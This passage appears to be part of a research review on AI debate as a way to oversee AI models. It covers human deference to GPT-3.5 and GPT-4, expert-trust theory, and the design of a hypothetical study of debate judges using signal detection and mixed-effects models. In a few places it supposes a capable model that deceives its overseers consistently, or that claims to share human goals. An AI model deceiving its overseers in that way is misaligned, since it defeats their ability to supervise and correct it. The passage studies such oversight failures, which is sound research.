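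Many practical questions combine the two. Hahn and Oaksford discuss the argument that legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use, whose strength depends both on how likely that outcome is and on how bad it would be. Two judges who agree on the facts can therefore reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both judges agree that the chance is 30% and that legalisation would otherwise bring a benefit worth 2 units. If one counts the harm as 10 units, the expected harm is 3 and that judge should oppose legalisation. If the other counts it as 5, the expected harm is 1.5 and that judge should support it.

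A developer who saw only those verdicts couldn't tell this disagreement from one caused by a factual error. Asking the judges separately how likely the outcome is and how much it matters would show the difference. Evidence could prove the first answer wrong, but marking a judge down for the second would only measure how far the judge's values are from those of the person who wrote the answer key.

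## How much should a judge defer to an authority, and how much do judges defer?

Judges who can't assess an argument themselves have to rely partly on signs of who is likely to know. For example, someone with no medical training may understand every sentence of a debate about surgery and still not know which debater has the better evidence. When people in experiments could see an AI model's answer, they relied on it heavily, and trying to check it made them more confident on average even when it was wrong.

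### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who disagree. By a novice he means someone who has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help, but most of them cannot separate two copies of one AI model:

| Evidence about the experts | Can it favour one of two copies of the same model? |
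|---|---|
| The arguments they give | Yes |
| Agreement from other experts | Yes, if the others are at least partly independent |
| Credentials and ratings from people who assess experts | No, both copies have the same ones |
| Interests and biases | No, if both copies earn the same reward for winning |
| Track record | No, both copies have the same one |

Judges in debate experiments usually can't consult anyone else, which leaves only the arguments.

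Asking more copies of the model would not help much. Goldman compares this kind of agreement to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each accepting a claim $H$. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

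If the follower is just as likely to agree with the guru when $H$ is false as when it is true, the last fraction is 1 and the follower's opinion adds nothing. A model that is right 75% of the time on two-option questions gives a ratio of 3. Ten copies that always answer alike also give 3, while ten independent models of the same accuracy that all agree would give $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The arithmetic for identical copies is hard to dispute, though Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

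A judge can learn a lot from knowing an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A judge can't use this clue to choose between two debaters with the same incentive to win. The debaters may also share a bias. Goldman warns that novices find it very hard to detect a bias that affects a whole field. Similarly, if the debaters are copies of one model and training has left both with the same false belief, neither may challenge it.

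He considers track records perhaps the best evidence, because novices can often check a prediction that they could never have made. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. When two copies of an AI model debate, the model's record doesn't help a judge decide which copy to believe. But a developer could keep a record of how often winning debaters turn out to be right on questions whose answers emerge later. A good record would be a reason to trust the verdicts, at least on similar questions.

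### Following the argument or judging the performance

Arguments can help a novice in two ways. The first is what Goldman calls direct justification, in which the novice has reason to accept an argument's premises and understands how they support its conclusion. Suppose a debate is about whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries, and one debater points out that the last inspection took place before a flood damaged the foundations. A judge who can check the dates and see why they matter has direct justification.

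The debaters then argue about how quickly cracks spread in wrought iron, which the judge knows nothing about. One debater answers every point, and the other leaves several unanswered. The judge can't tell whether the answers are correct, but may infer that the debater who gave them knows more and so is more likely to be right about the bridge. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He thinks it can be reasonable, but warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people are paid well for a convincing one, as in adversarial legal systems.

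This inference has to change when the debaters are copies of one model. Both have the same knowledge, so a better performance can't be a sign of greater expertise and can only suggest that one side was easier to defend. The judge then needs a reason to think that the true side is usually easier to defend. Irving and colleagues offer one when they claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is false for some kind of question, the judge can learn little about the answer from the performance.

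In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and colleagues described, the honest debater can't point to the flaw and so performs worse. A judge who couldn't follow the argument and relied on how well each side debated would choose the wrong side for a seemingly good reason.

### Questions for an expert

In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) recommends questioning an expert's argument instead of deciding whether to trust the expert. The Critical Thinking Academy's *Expert Identification Problem* (2024) lists six questions to use for this, about the expert's knowledge, field, exact claim, reliability, agreement with other experts, and evidence.

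Suppose a rater reads an AI model's claim that a clause in a tenancy contract is unenforceable. The rater would ask how good the model is at legal questions, and at the tenancy law of the right country in particular. The rater would also check whether the model's wording was "unenforceable" or only "possibly unenforceable", and whether its training rewarded it for telling tenants what they want to hear. Finally, the rater would check whether lawyers agree, and whether the court case the model cites exists and supports the claim.

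A bad answer to one of these questions weakens the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Walton explains this with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. In the same way, an invented court case gives the rater no reason to think that the clause is enforceable. A debate judge who catches one side in such an error should return to the view they held before hearing that argument, unless the error also suggests that the debater had nothing better to offer.

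Walton notes that people trust experts' statements too much and find it hard to question them. A clever arguer can exploit this by making anyone who raises a doubt look presumptuous. Debate has an advantage over consultancy here because an opponent has good reason to raise doubts that a judge might not think of or might feel unqualified to express.

People can also give a speaker too little credit. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the unfairness of believing someone less than they deserve because of prejudice. She limits this form of injustice to cases of too little credibility, but *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2020) argues that too much credibility based on a stereotype can also harm the speaker. A rater can make both mistakes about an AI system, whether or not an AI system can be wronged. For example, a rater might reject a sound proof because a machine wrote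 it, or accept an unsupported medical claim because the model is good at mathematics.

In a debate between copies of the same AI, a general distrust of AI applies to both sides and shouldn't favour either. Prejudice can still affect the verdict if a debater quotes a person, for example a patient whose account the judge takes less seriously than a doctor's. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that credibility can be a finite good, so giving someone too much or too little of it can wrong people. A debate judge's confidence is literally finite, because the probabilities of the two answers must add up to 100%. Any undeserved confidence in one answer therefore lowers confidence in the other.

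### Knowing the answer or trusting the model

Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. They suggested that questioning the model carefully had helped. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found signs of a simpler explanation.

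On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages per question when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A judge who defers to a model only on questions they can't answer can outscore both the model and their own unaided judgment. For example, someone who knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest would score 70% on average. Suppose a model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. By answering what they know and copying the model on everything else, the person would score $40\%+0.6\times75\%=85\%$ without evaluating any of the model's reasoning. This advantage over the model disappears once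 a better model correctly answers every question the person knows.

The message counts don't prove that this happened. People probably asked more about the questions they found hardest, and would have done worse on those anyway. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the other test, which used long stories that participants had no time to finish. They point out that already knowing some answers would not have helped on that test.

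### When people overruled the model

To reduce the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not exactly how often.

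Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer.

There is a simple rule for when overruling a model pays. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge's accuracy on two-option questions is then

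$$a(1-f)+(1-a)c.$$

This is better than always deferring only if $c/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the judge must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate of rejecting right ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the judge must do so at more than 19 times that rate.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, or 18%. The first rate is about twice the second. With a model that was right 60% of the time, that would have been enough for participants to do better than if they had always accepted its answer, but this model was right 75% of the time.

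Some of the 72 were not really corrections. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although its original answer was wrong. In 40 others, people found contradictions in what it said or worked out the right answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a more capable model that deceived people consistently.

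Judges would have scored higher by always deferring to the model, but they would have provided no supervision. If developers used the verdicts as a training reward, a judge who accepted every answer would reward the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Average accuracy can therefore be a misleading way to compare judges, especially when the model is usually right.

### Reading arguments for both answers

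Before talking to GPT-3.5, half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer, which Recchia and colleagues compare to a one-turn debate. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The planned test of whether the arguments improved accuracy found no significant effect.

Reading the arguments made people less deferential. Someone who began at 50% and moved by the average amount would end up 74% confident in the model's answer with the arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who read the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. This difference was highly significant, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

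Any warning that made people trust the model less could have the same effect, even if it didn't help them tell which answers were wrong. The researchers found no sign that the arguments reduced deference more when the model was wrong than when it was right. But deferring less normally lowers accuracy when the model is right, and they found no clear loss there. It is therefore unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise mistakes or only made them more willing to disagree.

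The group that had not read the arguments did better on the Brier score, a measure of how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth. Recchia and colleagues think this is because those people were more confident in the model and the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have made their score worse.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

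Seven minutes per question may not have been enough to catch a model's mistakes, so Recchia and colleagues gave people more time in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

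Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. Those who got the list were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts later looked at the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted it. One reasoned that "more often than not, AI is correct".

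Failing to find a mistake can justify more confidence, but only if the search had a fair chance of finding one. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer and researches it. The search finds contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should raise the person's confidence to 82%, and finding something should lower it to 43%. Most searches on wrong answers would therefore raise confidence, but average confidence in those answers would fall to about 66%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

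Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants may also have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake in 20 minutes, or they may still have been coming to accept GPT-4's answer. The experiment had no group that saw the answer and gave a final probability without doing research, so it can't separate these explanations.

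Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points if each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right. The scores in the main groups were probably so similar because people who copy the same model get the same questions right and wrong.

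Two of the ten people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group of ten was small and recruited separately, so this isn't a fair test of whether seeing the answers made judges less accurate. The results do suggest that showing judges a model's answer can make the verdict depend less on who judges without making it more accurate.

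### Why people criticise appeals to authority and still defer

People are critical of appeals to authority when they see them written out. In Deans-Browne and colleagues' rating task, these appeals scored 0.66 points lower than arguments that included evidence against their own conclusions. One appeal argued that abortion should remain legal mainly because President Biden supported it. The low scores somewhat surprised the researchers, since the appeals were easier to follow.

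People may still defer to an AI adviser despite those ratings. The authorities were celebrities, politicians and organisations, and the claims were political, with many participants already holding strong views on them. An adviser that is right 75% of the time on technical questions is a much better authority for someone who would otherwise be guessing. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite earlier work by Harris and colleagues, who found that people consider an authority's expertise and trustworthiness when they evaluate this kind of argument.

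Rating an argument is also different from deciding what to believe. A patient may have a good reason to take a drug because a doctor recommends it, even if the patient thinks the recommendation explains nothing about how the drug works. In Goldman's terms, that reason comes from the doctor's credentials or track record, not from an argument. Similarly, an AI adviser doesn't usually ask people to believe something because an AI said it. GPT-4 gave reasons for its answers, so participants could rely on its reputation without reading anything that looked like an appeal to authority.

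Researchers could measure the effect of the source by showing all judges the same argument, but telling some that a surgeon wrote it and others that an AI model did. A difference in their verdicts would not necessarily be a mistake, because a surgeon's opinion is useful evidence to someone who can't assess the argument. The difference would be harder to defend among judges who could check every step.

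### What debate removes and what it leaves

A judge who hears one consultant can reason that the system is usually right and accept its answer. In a debate between two copies of the same system, that reasoning supports both answers, so the judge needs another way to choose. This may be one reason debate does better than consultancy in some experiments. But consultants in those experiments were wrong half the time, so a judge who deferred to them would be wrong unusually often. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which any scalable oversight method beat a frontier model that chose its own answer.

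Deference can return if the judge knows or guesses which answer the model would give outside the debate. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The person may lean towards believing the model because it is often right about other things, or because their employer would prefer that result. Hiding the model's original answer won't help if the judge can easily guess it.

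Other signs of authority can still differ between the two sides, even when the same model writes both. One debater may write more fluently or sound more certain. A debater who admits that a question is difficult may seem less knowledgeable than an opponent who doesn't, even if the admission is accurate. Citations can also be signs of authority. A debater who cites a source the judge can't open is asking the judge to trust it. The quotation checks in Khan and colleagues' experiment partly solve this, but the judge still has to decide whether the quoted words support the claim.

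Such cues seem to have done little harm in Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, but those judges were experienced and could rely on quotations from the text. Judges in a debate about surgery would often have no passage that settled the question, and might have to decide mostly by which debater sounded more like a surgeon.

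## How can an experiment test whether judges track argument quality?

Judges can reach accurate verdicts without responding to good arguments, since the debater with the correct answer may also sound more expert. To test whether judges track argument quality, researchers need to vary the quality of each side's arguments without changing which side is right, and see whether the verdicts change accordingly. None of the debate experiments with human judges described so far did this, but a hypothetical study can show what it would require.

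### Questions and arguments

The study uses 40 yes-or-no questions about subjects many people have opinions about, such as farming and energy. Experts agree on each answer, but few members of the public know it. One question is whether organic wheat needs more land per tonne than conventional wheat. It does, but people who favour organic farming would probably lean towards no. On other questions, the same people's opinions would favour the right answer. "Yes" is correct for half the questions, and neither supporters nor critics have an advantage across the whole set.

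Questions about obscure stories would be easier to check, but judges have no opinions about them, and political questions have no agreed answers.

Each side of each question has a good case and a weak case. The good case for "yes" is the average yields from many trials that grew both kinds of wheat side by side, and the weak case is a quote from a farmers' leader who dislikes organic methods. The good case for "no" is a trial in which heavily manured organic plots matched conventional ones for several years. This is real evidence for a false answer, because such a result would be more likely if organic wheat needed no extra land. The weak case for "no" is that organic wheat sells for a higher price.

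The good and weak cases should differ as little as possible except in quality. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, who made bad explanations by replacing the key information in good ones with a restatement or something irrelevant. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, used one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. Each gave a reason that was acceptable on its own, but only some of the reasons were relevant to the claim. One unsound argument claimed that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent programmes while watching them. The sound and unsound arguments did not differ significantly in length.

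Before the study starts, people with opposing opinions should check the labels. They would treat every premise as true and rate only how well it supports the conclusion. Replacing "organic" and "conventional" with "method A" and "method B" would make it harder for them to favour their own side.

With two versions of each side's case, there are four possible pairings. The true side might win these shares of the verdicts:

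| | False side has a good case | False side has a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| True side has a good case | 60% | 85% |
| True side has a weak case | 35% | 60% |

These invented judges track argument quality. A good case's share of the verdicts is 25 percentage points higher than a weak one's, whether its side is right or wrong. But the true side wins 60% of the time even when the two cases are equally good. This may be because some judges already know the answer, or because the true side's cases are better in ways that the labels don't capture. Judges who knew most of the answers and ignored the arguments might choose the true side about 80% of the time in all four pairings.

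Overall accuracy is only 60%, because the true side has the worse case as often as the better one. In a real debate, the honest debater would presumably have the better case more often, so the same judges might be more accurate.

Letting AI debaters argue freely and having experts grade the transcripts afterwards would be more realistic, but if judges picked the better case, it would be hard to tell what had persuaded them. The true side would usually get the higher grade, and good cases might also be longer or more fluent. With scripting, however, writers must prepare replies for all four pairings, and these may be less inventive than a live opponent's.

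### Measuring beliefs before the debate

Judges report their general opinions in a survey about two weeks before the debates. Wolfe and Kurby similarly surveyed 632 students about several beliefs on a nine-point scale, then invited those with strong views on both of the study's topics to the first experiment. Of the 254 who qualified, 40 took part. An early survey makes judges less likely to have their stated opinions in mind when they read a debate. But some people will drop out, and others may change their minds before the debates begin.

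The researchers also need to know what judges think about the specific question. Asking for a probability before and after the debate shows how much each person's view changed, but people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. Using a separate group that answers without reading a debate avoids this problem, but it requires more people and shows only the average change. If accuracy is 10 points higher with debate, 10 people in every 100 may have improved, or 30 may have improved while 20 got worse.

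The study can combine the two by having half the judges give a probability before and after reading, and the other half only afterwards. If both halves end up with similar answers, stating a view first probably made little difference.

Another small group gives a probability, reads something unrelated, and gives a probability again. This shows how much answers change without a debate. The check matters most when judges start out mostly wrong, as they did in Carro and colleagues' debate group.

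### Assigning transcripts to judges

Each of the four pairings appears in two speaking orders, which makes eight versions of each question and 320 transcripts. Every judge reads eight transcripts, each on a different question and in a different version. With 240 judges, this gives 1,920 verdicts, or six per transcript. As far as possible, three of the six judges who read a transcript lean towards "yes" on its question and three lean towards "no".

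Having each person judge several debates lets researchers compare how the same person responds to good and weak cases. But judges may also learn as they go, noticing after a few transcripts that some cases are mostly padding and starting to look for it. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person a single debate, but one verdict can't show whether a person generally leans towards "yes" or was responding to that debate. In the model study, the researchers can analyse the 240 first debates separately. If the results differ from those of later debates, judges have probably changed how they judge.

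Wolfe and Kurby mixed in 20 arguments on unrelated topics. Believers and disbelievers were about equally good at judging these, so a difference between the two groups on spanking or television violence would probably not have come from general reasoning ability. An AI debate experiment could make the same check by including one or two debates on subjects that nobody has opinions about.

The judges read finished transcripts so that they all respond to the same words, but this design can't show whether a judge would think of the question that exposes a weak case. Researchers could let a few judges question the debaters, then give transcripts of those debates to other people. If the readers judged as well as the questioners, the debaters' answers would matter more than asking the questions oneself.

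### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Two groups can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose group A accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while group B accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. In a debate, accepting a claim means siding with the "yes" debater.

Signal detection theory, which researchers have long used to study how people detect faint lights and sounds, separates two reasons for accepting a claim. It assumes that every claim gives the judge some impression of strength, and that the judge accepts the claim if this exceeds a threshold. True claims tend to seem stronger than false ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim. Response bias, written $C$, describes where the judge has put the threshold. If $H$ is the share of true claims that the judge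 accepts and $F$ is the share of false ones,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad C=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. $C$ is negative when the judge accepts claims readily and positive when the judge is reluctant to accept them.

For group A, $z(80\%)$ is 0.84 and $z(40\%)$ is −0.25, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.09 and a $C$ of about −0.29. Group B has the same sensitivity and the opposite bias:

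| | $d'$ | $C$ | Accuracy if 50% of claims are true | If 80% are true | If 20% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| Group B | 1.09 | +0.29 | 70% | 64% | 76% |

Supporters of organic farming might respond like group A to claims that favour it, while critics might respond like group B. Supporters would then look like better judges if most of those claims were true, and critics would if most were false.

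Wolfe and Kurby illustrate the method with the same acceptance rates, but for sound and unsound arguments instead of true and false claims. Their participants had to "decide if the reason given supports the claim made". In the first experiment, agreeing with a claim had no clear effect on how well people told sound arguments from unsound ones, but it made them more willing to call any argument acceptable. A second experiment, with 118 students, included people without strong views, who were no better at telling the arguments apart than believers and disbelievers.

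In the model study, researchers can calculate judges' sensitivity to argument quality as well as to truth. For quality, $H$ is how often judges choose "yes" when "yes" has the better case, and $F$ is how often they choose "yes" when "no" has the better case. Judges could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that a simple comparison of $C$ can't show which of two causes produced a difference. Judges may have a lower threshold for arguments they agree with, or all such arguments, good and bad, may seem stronger to them, perhaps because they find the premises more believable. Instructions to be stricter might help in the first case, while the second might call for evidence about the premises.

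Sensitivity is also hard to estimate from a few answers. If a judge rejects all five unsound arguments, $F$ is 0% and $z(F)$ has no finite value, so researchers have to adjust $F$. In Wolfe and Kurby's illustration, someone who accepts 80% of sound arguments and no unsound ones has a $d'$ of 2.12, which matches replacing 0% with 10%. Replacing it with 1% would give 3.17.

Pooling everyone's answers avoids this but can make judges look less sensitive than they are. Suppose one judge accepts 95% of true claims and 71% of false ones, and another accepts 29% and 5%. Each has a $d'$ of about 1.1. Their combined rates are 62% and 38%, which give a $d'$ of only 0.61 because the judges have different thresholds. Trippas and colleagues warn that averaging over different people and questions can distort results in this way.

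### How many judges does a transcript need?

Suppose judges score each transcript on how strongly it supports "yes". Some of the variation in scores comes from the transcripts, some from judges who tend to give high or low scores, some from how particular judges react to particular transcripts, and some from noise, such as a judge losing concentration. If the total variance is 1, for example, transcripts might contribute 0.5, judges 0.1, and individual reactions and noise together 0.4.

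Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from the transcripts. If a different set of $k$ judges reads each transcript, it is

$$R_k=\frac{0.5}{0.5+\dfrac{0.1+0.4}{k}}.$$

One judge gives a reliability of 0.50, two give 0.67, and five give 0.83. The six judges in the model study would give 0.86, so adding a sixth judge helps much less than adding a second.

These figures are for absolute scores, which depend partly on how generous each judge is. If all the judges read every transcript and only the ranking matters, a generous judge raises all the scores equally, so the 0.1 drops out of the calculation. The reliability of one judge's ranking would then be $0.5/0.9$, or 0.56.

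The 0.4 is harder to interpret. Part of it may come from lasting differences between judges, called evaluator dependence, such as one judge being impressed by statistics and another distrusting them. The rest may be chance. If each judge scores a transcript only once, researchers cannot separate the two.

Some judges therefore need to score the same transcript again, perhaps a month later. If the 0.4 consists of 0.3 for individual reactions and 0.1 for noise, a different judge would often give a different score, but the same judge's two scores should have a correlation of $0.5+0.1+0.3=0.9$. If it consists of 0.05 for individual reactions and 0.35 for noise, the correlation should be only 0.65, and the same judge might give a different score on another day. Judges who remember their original scores will seem more consistent than they are. Waiting a month should reduce this effect, though some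 judges will not come back.

Adding judges doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose the transcript variance is 0.5, of which 0.3 reflects argument quality and 0.2 reflects a taste for confident wording that every judge has. Quality would account for 30% of the variance in scores with one judge, 50% with five, and 60% with an unlimited number. Reliability would approach 1, even though the remaining 40% came from the taste for confident wording. Only a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judges can reveal this error, so the good and weak labels have to come from another source.

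The total number of judges also matters, especially for comparing belief groups. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in how beliefs affected accuracy across their five protocols. An effect that statisticians conventionally call "medium" is large for right-or-wrong verdicts. The accuracy gap between the two belief groups would typically have to be about 25 points wider or narrower under a protocol than its average across all five. With the 507 people who took part, the gap would still have to differ from that average by about 16 points.

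### A single model for judges and transcripts

A mixed-effects model can estimate all these influences together. It combines effects that apply to everyone, such as the average effect of quality, with adjustments for each judge and transcript. For the model study, the chance that judge $j$ chooses "yes" after reading transcript $t$ could be

$$P_{jt}=\Phi\left(\beta_0+\beta_QQ_t+\beta_BB_{jt}+\beta_{QB}Q_t|B_{jt}|+\beta_TT_t+u_j+v_t\right).$$

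$Q_t$ is +1 if "yes" has the better case, −1 if "no" does, and 0 if they are equal. $B_{jt}$ is the judge's earlier belief, from −1 for a firm "no" to +1 for a firm "yes". $T_t$ is +1 if "yes" is true and −1 if it is false. $u_j$ is the judge's general lean towards "yes", and $v_t$ is any other effect of the transcript on all its readers. $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. The full model would also include speaking order, the strength of belief on its own, and an effect for each question, since eight transcripts share the same subject.

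Judges track quality if $\beta_Q$ is positive, and they favour their existing beliefs if $\beta_B$ is positive. The interaction, $\beta_{QB}$, is negative if quality matters less to judges with strong beliefs. If $\beta_T$ is positive, judges favour the true answer for some reason other than the labelled quality of the arguments, such as already knowing it. Trippas and colleagues show that this kind of model, a probit regression, is mathematically the same as a simple version of signal detection theory. Estimating every judge's lean in one model also avoids the distortion from pooling.

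Suppose $\beta_Q$ is 0.8, $\beta_B$ is 0.6, and the other terms are zero. A judge with no opinion will choose "yes" 79% of the time when it has the better case and 21% of the time when it has the worse one. For a judge who firmly expects "no", the figures are 58% and 8%. The model has no interaction, yet quality makes a difference of 58 points for the first judge and 50 for the second. Percentages can't go below zero, so a weak case has less room to hurt a side the judge already rejects.

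The effect of argument quality may also differ between judges and between questions. A statistical model that ignores this variation will give intervals that are too narrow. Deans-Browne and colleagues accounted for it in their study of political arguments, where good arguments scored 1.45 points above appeals to authority (95% interval 0.90 to 2.01). The interval is wide for about 1,200 ratings, mainly because they all concerned the same eight topics. Adding topics would have narrowed it much more than recruiting more people.

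Their estimate for belief looks more precise. Going from one end of the belief scale to the other changed a rating by about 1.5 to 2.4 points, judging by the intervals for arguments on each side. But the researchers removed terms that the data could not support, and their final model did not let the effect of belief vary between people or topics. The true uncertainty may therefore be larger, and the ranges for belief and quality already overlap. So the averages overstate how certain it is that belief mattered more than quality in that comparison.

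### Two answers from the same ratings

The choice of statistical model can determine whether an experiment finds an interaction between belief and argument quality. In their 2023 study, Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed the same ratings of political arguments in two ways. A linear mixed model, which treats each step on the rating scale as equal, gave no evidence that belief changed how well people told good arguments from bad. When they instead divided the ratings into two categories and used signal detection, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. They had not expected this result, since people in experiments with syllogisms sometimes do worse when they find the conclusion believable.

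An invented example shows how both results could come from the same data:

| Reader's view of the conclusion | Good arguments accepted | Bad arguments accepted | Difference | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 1.52 |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 |
| Strongly in favour | 95% | 55% | 40 points | 1.52 |

The difference in percentage points is the same in every row, so a linear analysis shows no interaction. Signal detection analysis treats a difference near 0% or 100% as harder to achieve, so it shows greater sensitivity in people with strong views. Deans-Browne and Singmann suggest that such a non-linear relationship may explain their results.

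The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose readers accept 60% of good arguments and 20% of bad ones when they disagree with the conclusion, and 93% of good arguments and 64% of bad ones when they agree. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 29, which looks like a loss of judgement, but $d'$ is about 1.1 in both cases. Trippas and colleagues explain that linear analyses can make a change in response bias look like a change in sensitivity, and that more data only makes this error look more certain. They reanalysed 22 studies of syllogisms, with 993 participants, and found that believable conclusions did not generally make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

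Dividing the ratings into two categories may also have affected the 2023 result. If 4 and above counts as "good", a judge who rates two arguments 6 and 4 is treated as seeing no difference between them, even though that gap is larger than the one between 4 and 3, which does count. The two analyses treated the ratings differently and also used different models, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

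Later studies have not settled this. Deans-Browne and colleagues found no interaction in 2024, even when they tested specifically for an effect of strong beliefs in either direction. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* also found none. But both studies again used linear models, so they could have missed the same pattern. Wolfe and Kurby used signal detection and found no interaction, though with much shorter arguments and a choice between only "acceptable" and "flawed".

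A better analysis would keep all six points of the rating scale and estimate the threshold between each pair of neighbouring ratings, as in the signal detection model that Trippas and colleagues describe. Researchers should also decide in advance which measure suits their question. If they want to know how often a better case will win, they should use differences in percentage points. If they want to know whether beliefs interfere with a person's ability to recognise a better case, $d'$ is more suitable because it accounts for the person's threshold.

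### Scoring the judges' confidence

So far the verdicts have been simple choices, but a judge who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure are making different claims. The Brier score takes this into account. If a judge gives probability $p_i$ to the chosen answer on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

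Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Selective accuracy is a different measure, which keeps only verdicts above a chosen level of confidence and asks how many of them are right. The share that remains is called coverage. These three invented judges are all right 70% of the time:

| Judge | Brier score | Coverage at 75% confidence or more | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
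| Always says 70% | 0.21 | 0% | none kept |
| Always says 95% | 0.27 | 100% | 70% |
| Says 90% on half the questions and is right on 90% of them; says 50% on the rest and is right on 50% | 0.17 | 50% | 90% |

The first judge is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which verdicts to trust. The second judge's Brier score is worse than it would have been with an answer of 50% every time. The third judge is the most useful, because a developer can act on the confident verdicts and send the others to someone else.

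Carro and colleagues report selective accuracy for people who had read a debate. With no confidence threshold, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and to 75.0% at 85 or more, but the higher threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so its numbers are not probabilities. Someone with no confidence in a choice between two answers should give it a probability of 50%, not 0%. The model study asks for probabilities directly, so Brier scores can be calculated.

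Selective accuracy, which counts only the verdicts a judge is confident in, can be misleading when judges use different confidence thresholds. A cautious judge might keep only the ten easiest questions while a bolder one keeps thirty. It would be fairer to give all judges the same questions and compare their accuracy on the quarter of verdicts each is most confident in. This would still provide little evidence about the hard questions, where confident verdicts are rare and developers may need the most help.

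### Signs that something has gone wrong

Several faults in the design could make judges seem better or worse at tracking quality than they are. The data should contain signs of each:

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| Judges already know the answers | People who read no debate are often right, and the true side wins even when it has the worse case |
| Length affects the verdict | The longer case wins more often when both cases have the same quality label |
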